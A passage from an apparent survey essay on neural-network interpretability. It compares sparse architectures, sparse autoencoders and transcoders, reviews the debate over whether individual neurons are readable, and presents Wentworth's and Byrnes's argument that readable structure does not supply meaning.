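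The model is small, with five layers, and was trained on short children's stories. Korznikov and colleagues applied their text-sorting test to descriptions of 100 randomly chosen neurons.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Description score |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 0.866 |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Dense, same loss | 1,024 | 0.605 |

The dense model that predicted stories equally well scored much lower. Giving a dense model the same number of neurons helped only a little, so most of the improvement came from sparsity rather than width. The researchers also examined 20 random neurons by hand and found a specific concept for each. One responds to planning verbs, another to loud noises, and another to the moral at the end of a story.

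The researchers then looked for circuits. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. Eleven neurons were enough to reproduce 95 per cent of this, and switching them off reduced the probability to about a fifth of its original value. Some respond to single words, such as "something", and others to a hungry character or a name, while neurons in later layers promote "eat" directly. When they set the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value, "eat" became much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely.

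For 15 further prompts, the median circuit had 12 neurons, and 14 of the 15 reached the same standard with 50 neurons or fewer. It is fairer to compare 12 with the number of active neurons than with all 40,960 of the model's MLP neurons. At most 40 neurons are active on each token, which makes about 400 activations for a ten-token prompt.

These circuits are also narrower than OpenAI's, because each explains one prediction, whereas an OpenAI circuit must handle every example of a task. The procedure switches only MLP neurons on and off and leaves all the attention heads running. A reader can therefore see that the hunger neuron helped to produce "eat", but not how attention carried that information to the end of the sentence. The neurons in this model are readable, but the attention heads and the dense weights that determine when each neuron is active are not.

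### A dictionary fixed before training

Restricting an MLP's input is a more direct way to control what it uses. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) put a sparse layer in front of every MLP in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. The layer rewrites the residual stream as a sum of a few features from a very long list, and the MLP receives only that sum.

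Learning and storing a separate direction for each feature at every layer would take too much memory, so the ParityTransformer computes the directions from a fixed formula. The formula takes a feature's number in binary and assigns a subset of the binary digits to each coordinate of the direction. The coordinate is 1/√d if its subset contains an even number of 1s and −1/√d if it contains an odd number, where *d* is the width of the residual stream.

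When *d* = 4, each coordinate is ½ or −½. Let the first coordinate use no digits, the second use the last digit, the third use the first digit, and the fourth use both.

| Feature number | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 | Coordinate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | ½ | −½ | ½ | −½ |
| 10 | ½ | ½ | −½ | −½ |

The dot product of these directions is ¼ − ¼ − ¼ + ¼ = 0, so they are exactly perpendicular. Longer lists must have some overlap, so Mack and colleagues choose the subsets with a method from the theory of error-correcting codes, which guarantees that the dot product of any two features is never larger in size than

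2/√d + 1/d

For *d* = 2,048, this is about 0.045, compared with 1 for a feature and itself. The formula can produce about four million directions at that width.

The model scores a first group of features and keeps the strongest ones. It then scores only the features that a fixed tree links to those, so it does not compare its input with the whole list of features.

The design also makes the active features the MLP's only input, so the MLP cannot use anything they leave out. This rules out one of the main doubts about feature dictionaries, that they may describe patterns the network never uses.

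Neither guarantee gives the features a meaning. Mack and colleagues assume that training will arrange the network's information to fit any list of nearly perpendicular directions. The evidence is mixed. Descriptions of the model's features scored 0.80, lower than the 0.86 and 0.89 for two kinds of sparse autoencoder trained on a comparable dense model. But the researchers could change the model's answers in three well-studied tasks by editing fewer features than they needed to edit with the autoencoders. Positive and negative activations of the same feature usually had unrelated meanings, so the researchers treat each feature as two.

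The MLP's input is readable, but the dense weights inside the MLP are not. The attention heads still take the full residual stream as input, including information the features don't capture. When Mack and colleagues also put the sparse layer before attention, the models predicted text about equally well but were harder to interpret.

### Codes and experts

*Codebook Features* (2023) describes an earlier sparse layer at the output of a component. After an MLP or an attention head computes a vector, the model replaces it with a combination of a few vectors from a codebook learned during training, and only this combination goes on to the residual stream. The codes give a person a short list of the states a component can be in, but do not show how the component reached a given state. Someone also has to interpret each code after training. Gao and colleagues note in their survey that the published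 tests used fairly small models and few tasks.

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to some of its small networks, called experts. If each expert handled one subject, the list of experts used for a token would roughly explain how the model treated it. But with only a few dozen experts, each must cover many subjects.

MONET, which Park, Ahn, Kim and Kang presented in 2025, uses hundreds of thousands of very small experts. Storing each one separately would be impractical, so the model assembles them from shared parts. For example, 500 first halves and 500 second halves can form 250,000 experts. The expert is the part a person can interpret, provided it has specialised. Someone still has to work out what it specialises in, and the router that chooses experts remains opaque. According to the survey, having more experts also makes training more sensitive to routing, and some experts may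 be little used.

*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) aims instead to make the neurons inside the experts readable. Its model, MoE-X, uses ReLU to keep most of an expert's neurons at zero, and its router tends to select experts whose activations are easier to interpret. An expert as a whole may still cover many subjects.

Some of this benefit may appear without any special design. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) trained probes to detect concepts in ordinary mixture-of-experts models and in dense ones. In the experts, a single neuron was often enough for nearly perfect detection, while dense models usually needed a combination of neurons. This seems to conflict with Korznikov and colleagues' view that active units in mixture-of-experts models remain polysemantic, but both could be right. The probes tested only selected concepts, and a neuron that detects one of them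 well might also respond to something that wasn't tested.

### Sparse attention added after pretraining

All these designs affect MLPs or individual weights, and most require training a new model. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) start from a trained model and remove most of its attention links, each of which lets one token read from another.

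An ordinary attention head gives every available token at least a tiny share of its attention. Draye and colleagues add a gate to each link, which is open with probability σ(*q* · *k*), where *q* is the reading token's query, *k* is the other token's key, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If *q* · *k* is 4, the gate is open 98 per cent of the time, and if it is −4, only 2 per cent. A closed gate blocks the link completely. Further training then minimises

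expected number of open links, subject to loss ≤ τ

where τ is slightly above the original model's loss. While the loss is below the limit, training pushes harder to close gates, and when the loss goes over the limit, it eases off.

The sparse version of GPT-2 kept 0.22 per cent of its links, and that of OLMo-7B kept 0.44 per cent. The researchers needed 61 attention heads in the original GPT-2, and 9 in the sparse version, to account for 90 per cent of the model's preference for the right answer when it had to continue a repeated sequence of letters. Over several tasks in both models, the sparse versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5 to 97 times fewer connections.

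Sparsity makes the attention pattern readable in a small model trained to add two-digit numbers. In the sparse version, the first layer attends to the two digits it has to add, and the next layer attends to the carried digit only when there is one. In the dense version, the same information is spread across all the tokens.

An open link shows which token a head read from but not what it copied. To study what heads copy, Draye and colleagues trained a feature dictionary on GPT-2's MLPs, which the method leaves dense. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", they could trace most of the influence of "large" on the answer "small" through five heads, compared with more than forty in the original model. They warn that sparse circuits "should not be treated as complete explanations of model behaviour".

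## The case for reading ordinary networks

Draye and colleagues had to alter GPT-2 to make its attention readable, and most sparse designs need a new model. Other researchers argue that ordinary training already leaves readable structure in a network, so they can study the models people use without changing them. They disagree about whether the meaningful units are individual neurons or directions spread across many neurons, which a second model has to extract.

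### Sparse autoencoders

The argument for extraction starts from superposition. If features overlap in a network's activations, a longer list of numbers might give each feature its own entry. A sparse autoencoder learns to produce such a list. It takes an activation vector *x* and computes

a = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The first line gives each feature in the dictionary an activation, and the second rebuilds *x* from the active features. Every feature has a row in *W_enc*, which is the direction that the autoencoder tests for, and a column in *W_dec*, which is the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction. The *b* terms are constants. Training minimises

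‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ aᵢ

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error, and the second penalises activity, which pushes most features to zero. Many versions drop the penalty and keep only the *K* largest activations, as the Sparse Transformer does with its neurons.

In the earlier example, three features share two dimensions, along (0, 1), (0.87, −0.5) and (−0.87, −0.5). Suppose the autoencoder has learned exactly these directions and its constants are zero. If only the first feature is present, ReLU again removes the error, and x̂ is (0, 1), the same as *x*. One feature is on and two are off, so a person no longer has to interpret a coordinate that mixes all three.

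If the first two features are both present, *x* is (0.87, 0.5). The autoencoder turns on the right two features, but each only at 0.5, so x̂ is (0.43, 0.25), half of *x*. Doubling the encoder's weights would fix this case but make the reconstruction in the first case twice as large as it should be. Features overlap far less in a space with thousands of dimensions, but a real autoencoder's weights are still a compromise between such cases, and some error remains.

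### Tracing circuits with transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network, but not how the next layer transforms them. Suppose one autoencoder finds a feature for Polish surnames just before an MLP, and another autoencoder finds a feature just after it. An experiment on one sentence may show that the first feature helps to activate the second, but it cannot show whether English surnames would have the same effect, or whether Polish surnames always do. The MLP's neurons lie between the two features, and because each neuron is nonlinear, the first feature's effect on the second depends on the rest of the input.

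To get around this problem, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train a dictionary to do the MLP's job. A transcoder has the same two-line formula as a sparse autoencoder, but *x* is now the MLP's input and the target is the MLP's output:

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

Here TC(x) is the transcoder's output and the *z*'s are its feature activations. Once trained, the transcoder can replace the MLP, and the path from a feature in one layer to a feature in a later one becomes simple. If *dᵢ* is the vector that the earlier feature writes and *eⱼ* is the direction that the later feature tests for, the earlier feature directly contributes

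zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

Only *zᵢ* depends on the text. If "Polish surname" writes (1, 0.5) and a later feature for people's full names tests for (0.6, 0.4), the dot product is 0.6 + 0.2, or 0.8. "Polish surname" then contributes 2.4 to the later feature in a text where its activation is 3, and nothing where its activation is 0. The 0.8 is the same in every text, again ignoring the rescaling between layers. If the earlier feature is at an earlier token, the calculation also includes the attention head that carries the information forward.

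To trace a circuit, a researcher picks a late feature, lists the earlier features that contribute most to it, keeps the top few, and repeats the process for each. Taking the same dot product with the vectors that represent the vocabulary shows which tokens would activate a feature, without running any text through the model. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". Dunefsky and colleagues concluded from these that the feature responds to European surnames, mainly Polish ones.

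They also tested whether transcoder features are as easy to read as those of sparse autoencoders. They examined the texts that most activated 50 features of each kind, without knowing which kind they were looking at. They found a clear pattern for 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features, and no pattern for one transcoder feature and four autoencoder features.

These transcoders leave attention unchanged. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) adds dictionaries for the queries, keys and values of GPT-2's attention heads, with about 10 to 20 query or key features active per token. A head's score for a pair of tokens then breaks down into matches between query features and key features. If the dictionaries reproduce the attention pattern well, a person could use these matches to see why one token attended to another.

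### What the dictionaries miss

Any part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct remains uninterpreted. Researchers often measure how much this matters by running the network on x̂ instead of *x* and checking how much worse it predicts the next token. The result can look very good: if the network's loss is 2.0 normally, 2.2 with the autoencoder in place, and 12.0 with the activations deleted, the autoencoder has recovered 9.8 of the 10 points of loss that deletion adds, or 98 per cent.

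Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, objected that such figures understate the damage, because the last small reductions in loss take the most computing power. Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model made it predict only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a circuit through several layers means inserting several dictionaries, which could make the damage worse. Neel Nanda replied that the right conversion from loss to computing power is hard to find. The estimate also predates two years of work on dictionaries, but an autoencoder could still miss half of a model's features and raise the loss only slightly, if the missing features are rare.

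Even with a perfect dictionary, the connections between features would be hard to interpret. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, point out that all features write to and read from the same residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are features. Their directions therefore overlap, and two unrelated features can have a large dot product. A value of 0.8 between "Polish surname" and some feature for chemistry would look like a meaningful connection even if the two never occurred together. The researchers had earlier found many such connections in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, between features that were never active together over millions of tokens. Someone still has to find out which of the possible connections listed in the fixed part of a transcoder's formula matter.

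### Rereading the early evidence

This effort is unnecessary if neurons are already readable. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues reported that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features, and built a method for tracing circuits through them. In October Cammarata went further and argued that the field had abandoned neurons because it misread its early evidence.

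Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image classifier. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They took this to mean that the network was storing "car" in a combination of unrelated neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Their 2020 article *Zoom In* introduced superposition with this example. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses the combination, so nothing was being stored there. He also knows of no other published circuit with the structure that their interpretation requires.

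Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 made sense, which was another reason for pessimism. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. In the retrained network, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, so the problem was caused by one old design rather than being a general rule.

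Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network over a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks use superposition, packing unrelated features together when they have too few neurons, the smallest versions should have the most confusing neurons. Instead, their neurons covered broader concepts. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one had separate neurons for specific kinds. This is better evidence against superposition than the rereading of a single circuit, because the two theories predict different results. But it comes from one family of image models, and *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* calls its general claim a working hypothesis.

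Evidence from an older image network supports the opposite view. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares the neurons of AlexNet with the principal components of its activations, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. Explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand. The result shows that ordinary training does not guarantee readable neurons, though Cammarata could reply that AlexNet, too, has an outdated architecture.

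Even if the superposition hypothesis turned out to be false, neurons would not have to be readable. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways in which a neuron can respond to unrelated things without superposition. In one of them, the features are exactly perpendicular but do not line up with the neurons. For example, a layer with two neurons could store two features along (1, 1) and (1, −1). The features do not overlap, but both neurons respond to both of them. A researcher would still have to find the right directions before reading the layer. The case for reading neurons therefore depends mostly on direct study of what they do.

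### Counting the jobs of a neuron

From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata and colleagues estimate that roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Earlier results were far worse. In 2023, the median neuron in Anthropic's study of a one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

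A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In the older networks that use ReLU, an activation is never negative, so each neuron has one pole. Most current language models use gated neurons, which compute two weighted sums of the input, a gate *g* and a second sum *u*, and multiply them:

activation = SiLU(g) × u

SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative numbers into small negative ones.

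| Gate *g* | Second sum *u* | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.3 |
| −3 | −2 | 0.3 |

A positive activation adds the neuron's output vector to the residual stream and a negative one subtracts it, so the two can have quite different effects. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) recommends examining all four combinations of signs separately, since a neuron's function sometimes differs greatly between them.

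Counting each pole separately makes the estimate easier to meet. A neuron that responded to boats when positive and to tax law when negative would count as two poles with one job each. If the exceptions were scattered at random, about 81 per cent of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) would have one main job at each pole, and those two jobs could still be unrelated.

The figure also depends on how strong an activation must be to count. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to voyages in general and to steam engines. Cammarata found that many apparent exceptions were errors of the tool. The *Titanic* neuron seemed to have unrelated functions partly because it activates just before the word "boat", and the tool had looked only at the preceding text. When Cammarata examined smaller samples more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97 per cent of poles were not arbitrary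 mixtures.

Cammarata cares more about why several things share a neuron than about the percentage. The proposed explanation, called "recursive generalization", is that neurons expand into related functions during training. For example, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step makes sense to someone who watched the neuron develop, but someone who saw only the finished neuron, without the middle step, would find two triggers that seem unrelated and have a hard time reading the neuron.

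### Sorting activations into modes

The companion paper by Tigges and colleagues (November 2026) lists three findings that would have counted against neurons as units: that single neurons rarely have an identifiable role in the network, that they respond strongly to inputs too varied for any short description to cover, and that the descriptions are too vague to predict when a neuron is active and how strongly. The researchers tested for each in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model.

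They first asked how many activations matter. For each token, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the others to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9 per cent, which would take a loss of 2.00 to about 2.06. The strongest 7.8 per cent of these activations therefore account for most of the model's performance, and a person might be able to ignore the rest. Bushnaq's objection to changes in loss that look small applies here too, since a 2.9 per cent increase could represent a good deal of lost training.

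Tigges and colleagues next examined what each neuron's strong activations are for. They sorted the activations by circuit rather than by the subject of the text, because two passages on different subjects may activate a neuron for the same reason. For each activation, they traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons used it, then grouped activations with similar causes and uses into modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but even those had few modes.

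Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- A language model used the description to decide whether a neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternatives were random texts.
- The researchers removed a neuron and put in activations that a model had predicted from its description. In the range of strong activations, this repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired.
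- Agents used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is easy to pass with a broad description, as is any detection test that uses random texts for comparison. The other two are harder to pass. A description that only fitted the examples it came from would be unlikely to produce record activations in new text.

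testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks whether the results would hold for unusual inputs. Researchers took up interpretability partly to anticipate surprising behaviour, and a description that works on familiar text may fail exactly where the model does something new. The suggested tests include nonsense, rules that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, and prompts designed to defeat its safety training. The texts that the agents wrote go a little way towards this, but they were designed to fit the descriptions, whereas nonsense and malicious prompts could reveal activity that no description mentions.

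### Reading neurons by what they add

Tigges and colleagues studied both causes and effects. Shone and Dunlap, in work for Anthropic's fellowship programme, concentrated on effects. They addressed three reasons researchers had given for abandoning neurons: a single neuron can be active on many unrelated inputs, the way the network represents a concept seems to change from layer to layer, and facts seem to be spread across many neurons.

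Their main illustration of the first is the "John" neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which responds to both a password cracker and a Gospel. It is polysemantic if judged by the texts that activate it, but what it adds does the same job both times. An existing automatic description of when the neuron is active did not mention "John", so a researcher who relied on it would have missed the connection.

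The neuron also shows why signs matter. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so in practice it subtracts its output vector. Anyone who looked up the tokens that the vector promotes would have found the ones the neuron suppresses.

To check how typical this neuron is, Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to translate neurons' output vectors into concepts. They tested these readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the sampled cases. This figure describes what neurons add, not the range of text they respond to, so the "John" neuron counts as a success even though its two triggers have little in common.

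On the second objection, they found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so a researcher does not need a new dictionary for each layer. They partly accepted the third objection, because it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact, so a person with time to read them all can still make sense of them.

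### More neurons to read in larger models

Later in November, inneratom-ai responded to the Goodfire papers with a study of the time needed in 23 open models. Seventeen were dense, meaning that every neuron is available for every token, and six were mixtures of experts. Tigges and colleagues had measured sparsity in only one model. The new study used their 2.9 per cent rise in loss as a limit and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token to stay within it.

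In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose about twentyfold. The number also rose in the other dense families, though much less steeply.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
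| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Some of the rise may come from how the study set its limit. Larger models start with a lower loss, so 2.9 per cent of that loss is a smaller amount and a stricter test, but this is unlikely to explain a twentyfold difference. On these figures, nobody could read everything the largest Gemma model does at a single token, even if every neuron were clear.

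The study also questions the 7.8 per cent figure. The Goodfire researchers' model has a shared expert that works on every token, in addition to the experts that the router chooses, and they had left the shared expert untouched. If that expert is counted, their procedure kept about 18 per cent of the active neurons. A more efficient procedure, which ranked all the neurons together, needed 12 per cent.

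Neurons inside experts may also look cleaner than they are. An expert receives only the tokens that the router sends it, so a neuron in an expert that mostly receives computer code has little chance to respond to recipes. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens. inneratom-ai did not run this check on the Goodfire researchers' model, whose router depends much less on which token it receives.

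The study counted neurons without interpreting them, so its results don't contradict the claim that most neurons have one main function. Its title, *LLMs are not already clean*, is true only if "clean" means that few neurons matter at a time. Someone who wants to explain one answer can still trace a small circuit, as Arora and colleagues do. The rising numbers are a much bigger obstacle to describing a whole model.

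### Compressing a sparse layer into a dense one

Researchers usually cannot know which features a neuron should contain, but Korznikov and colleagues created a case in which they did. They took one MLP layer of their Sparse Transformer, with 8,192 specialised neurons, and distilled it into a dense layer with only 1,024 neurons by training the dense layer to produce the same outputs from the same inputs. The dense layer matched the original closely, with a normalised error of 0.078, where 0 would be perfect.

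The researchers then measured how active each dense neuron was, on average, whenever a given sparse neuron was active. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80 per cent of the total for a typical sparse neuron, while it took about 150 sparse neurons to account for 80 per cent of a dense one. The four sparse neurons that contributed most to one dense neuron had little in common. One responded to "own" and promoted words for parts of the body, another responded to "they" and promoted verbs, a third responded to "together" and promoted "again" and "in", and the fourth responded to "upon" and promoted expressions of time.

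This is what superposition predicts. The weights of a dense neuron also resembled a weighted average of the weights of the sparse neurons it had absorbed, with a similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 for a random pairing. However, features that often occur together tended to share neurons in the dense layer. This fits less well, because a network that used superposition efficiently should keep such features apart. It is closer to Cammarata's idea that neurons take on related functions.

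The experiment shows that a dense layer can mix unrelated features, but it is weak evidence that ordinary training makes large models do so. The dense layer had to imitate 8,192 specialised neurons with only 1,024, so it could not learn simpler concepts instead. A network trained directly on text can, just as Cammarata's small image models learned a general car neuron. The original model is also tiny, and its features are mostly simple patterns of wording and plot because it was trained only on children's stories.

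The dense models that Korznikov and colleagues trained on the same stories are more relevant to the dispute because their training was ordinary. Their neurons were far harder to describe than the Sparse Transformer's, according to the description scores. That counts against the view that neurons are clean in every network, though each description came from a single request to a small language model, whereas Goodfire's agents could run experiments. Comparing small and large language models with the same description method would help separate the effect of size from that of better tools, but nobody has done this yet.

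### What counts as a readable unit

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a unit with a single meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* finds five criteria in use: the unit is active on a coherent set of inputs, it reliably detects one concept, a short description covers its behaviour, it has one causal role, or nobody can split it into smaller parts. A unit can meet one criterion and fail another. The "John" neuron has one causal role but no coherent set of inputs. A general car neuron has both, but a larger network would split it into several.

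| Position | A unit is readable if | What the criterion ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction with dictionaries | The texts that activate it share a clear pattern | Reconstruction error and interference between features |
| Cammarata | One sign of its activation has one main job, perhaps with related offshoots | Most weak activations |
| Tigges and colleagues | Its strong activations have few roles, and a short description predicts them | Weak activations |
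| Shone and Dunlap | It adds one concept at a time to the residual stream | How varied its triggers are |

Those who favour extraction set different standards. Dunefsky and colleagues looked for a pattern in the texts that activate a feature most strongly. In the discussion of Bushnaq's comment, another researcher, leogao, asked for an explanation that is both necessary and sufficient, so that the feature is active if and only if the explanation applies. Few neurons would pass this stricter test over their full range of activations, and many dictionary features might also fail it.

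Agreeing on what counts as readable would settle the argument over the "John" neuron, but not the disagreement about why neurons respond to several things. Superposition implies that a neuron's functions are an arbitrary collection, so knowing one doesn't help predict the others. If Cammarata is right, someone who knows a neuron's main function can guess where to look for the rest. This can be tested under any definition of "readable", for example by asking people who know only a neuron's main function to pick out its other functions from a list. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90 per cent estimate.

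## The case that readable structure does not supply meaning

Researchers who study neurons, dictionary features or sparse circuits eventually have to say what each unit stands for. Sceptics think this is most of the difficulty and that a tidier format barely makes it easier. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued this in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022). Many people regard the logic and probabilistic models in the title as the readable alternative to neural networks.

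### A causal model without its labels

Wentworth's example is a small model from the work of Judea Pearl, a pioneer of causal reasoning in computer science. The season affects how often it rains and how often a sprinkler runs. Either can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The model is a product of simple probabilities:

P(season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(rain | season) × P(wet | sprinkler, rain) × P(slippery | wet)

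Suppose that in summer it rains on 20 per cent of days and the sprinkler runs on 50 per cent, independently of the rain. If either happens, the pavement is wet 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise it is dry. Someone who sees a wet pavement should raise the probability of rain from 20 to 33 per cent, and lower it back to 20 on learning that the sprinkler ran.

The calculation never uses the labels, even though it looks like common sense. The same code could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how both affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. If random strings replaced the labels, every probability would stay the same, but a reader would no longer know what the model was about.

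Wentworth grants that connecting variables to the world is not the model's job, but holds that interpretability is about this connection. A neuron that reliably responds to trees is interpretable because it corresponds to trees. To find out whether a node labelled "tree" represents trees, a person would have to ignore the label and work out the meaning from what the node does, as they would for an unlabelled neuron. Wentworth sees an advantage in neural networks here, because nobody looks at an unlabelled unit and assumes they know what it means.

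The argument applies mainly to variables whose values a model has learned to compute, so it has less force against the restricted formulas that Rudin recommends. In the hospital's readmission rule, "admissions" is a count that a clerk enters, so the label identifies where the number came from. One commenter on the post attributed the difference to learning, arguing that a neural network would also be readable if its designer chose a meaning for every neuron and set the weights to match. Madsen and colleagues respond to the argument by training each concept variable on labelled text. This ties the variable's name to something outside the model, although the variable may still carry other information.

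Even without its labels, the sprinkler model still shows that the last variable depends on the others only through the fourth. Another commenter, who works on probabilistic programming (writing statistical models as programs), distinguished this structural interpretability from the interpretability of names. Some methods search only among programs built from meaningful parts. If such a method finds a program for a series of measurements, a reader can see directly from the program whether the series is periodic, follows a trend or changes abruptly.

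### A billion unnamed parameters

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, commented on Wentworth's post that he agreed with its main point but thought its title went too far. He imagined a task that takes *N* unlabelled parameters with deep learning and *M* with a probabilistic program. If *M* is 5 and *N* is 5,000, the program is obviously easier to interpret. If *M* is a trillion and *N* is a quadrillion, the program may still be easier in some sense, but nobody can read either one. Byrnes expects any system with general knowledge of the world to resemble the second case, since it would have to store everything from the colour of tyres to which inequality to try in a mathematical proof.

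Byrnes repeated the argument in 2024 in an exchange with Johannes Mayer, who hoped to make AI systems understandable by first working out how intelligence works. Byrnes wrote that a language model with a trillion unlabelled parameters and another system that does the same job with "only" a billion are both inscrutable. The smaller system would be somewhat less inscrutable, but Byrnes considered this a very minor reason to prefer it. Byrnes added that people already understand the procedures that train and run language models. Only the stored contents are unreadable, and putting them in a different format would not label them.

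In another comment on Wentworth's post, a reader doubts that *M* would usually be much smaller than *N*. On this view, a flexible probabilistic program needs about as many parameters as a deep network. It needs far fewer only if the modeller already understands the process well, as in a physics experiment, or if the data are so noisy that a simple model captures all there is to learn. Rudin expects simple models to compete with black boxes under the second condition.

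The number of unnamed parts still matters if machines can name them, because labelling a billion units takes about a thousandth of the work of labelling a trillion. Guide Labs and Goodfire have both used language models to write descriptions in bulk. Byrnes asked in 2022 how anyone would automatically put English labels on the intuitions that the physicist Edward Witten uses when thinking about mathematics. Describing neurons for Colorado or the *Titanic* doesn't show how to do that, because these concepts already have names.

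### Large programs that people can use

The probabilistic-programming researcher gave counterexamples to the idea that a useful model must be too complicated to read. The Unity game engine models the physical world, Pixar's RenderMan models light and image formation, and GLEAMviz simulates the spread of epidemics. Each may be too complex for any one person to understand, but people built them, use them and keep improving them.

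These programs fail Lipton's test of simulatability, since nobody could work through a whole run by hand. They can still be read in parts, and an engineer can understand the code for shadows without knowing the code for collisions. But people also named the parts as they wrote them. The researcher accepted that the difficult step was getting a machine to produce such a program, and that program synthesis was still at an early stage in 2022. Byrnes agreed that small learned programs can be both readable and useful, citing one that recognises handwritten characters, but doubted that this would hold for a program a billion times more complicated.

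Mayer's defence of code was different. Code is made of discrete steps, so a person can prove things about it and rewrite it in a simpler form without changing what it does. Addition on a clock face shows how. Nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock, which a programmer would write as

(a + b) mod 12

Networks that learn this kind of addition tend to use waves instead. In a simplified version, the network gives each possible answer *c* the score

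cos(2π(a + b − c) / 12)

and picks the highest. For 9 and 5, the answer 2 scores 1 and the answer 3 scores 0.87. The wave version would be harder to understand than the first formula even if someone wrote it in clean code. But anyone can prove that the two always agree by checking all 144 pairs of hours, and then keep the shorter one.

Byrnes replied that the example is unusual because the short formula has no unlabelled parameters. A more realistic choice would be between an image classifier with 100 million weights and one with 5 million lines of code and a million meaningless variable names. The code would be somewhat easier to study, but there is a limit to how much it could be simplified, because a program that recognises tens of thousands of kinds of object cannot be short. A proof also needs an exact statement of what to prove, such as "the answer is (a + b) mod 12", but nobody can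 describe exactly the real world in which an AI system will act.

Leonhart (2026), in *A new approach to interpretability*, discusses exact rewriting and calls Wentworth's post the standard objection to it. A program in Leonhart's language, Sutra, compiles into a small neural network. After training, the new parameters go back into the source code, and the revised code compiles into a network that matches the trained one to the precision of the computer's arithmetic. Anyone can check the match without knowing what the variable names mean. So far this works only for certain parameters in certain programs. A plain list of weights would also reproduce the trained network exactly, so the match is less informative than it sounds. The code adds something only if its structure helps a person follow the computation, which the sceptics doubt for large models.

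### A readable format put to another use

Wentworth argues that a format does not supply meaning. *The optimizer won't just guess your intended semantics* adds that even if a designer assigns a meaning to every part of a format, the best solution may use the parts for something else. Its main example, credited to Vivek Hebbar, begins with Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction. The method considers every possible computer program and keeps those that correctly predict the observations so far. These programs can have any form, so a person would not know where in a program to look for its representation of diamonds.

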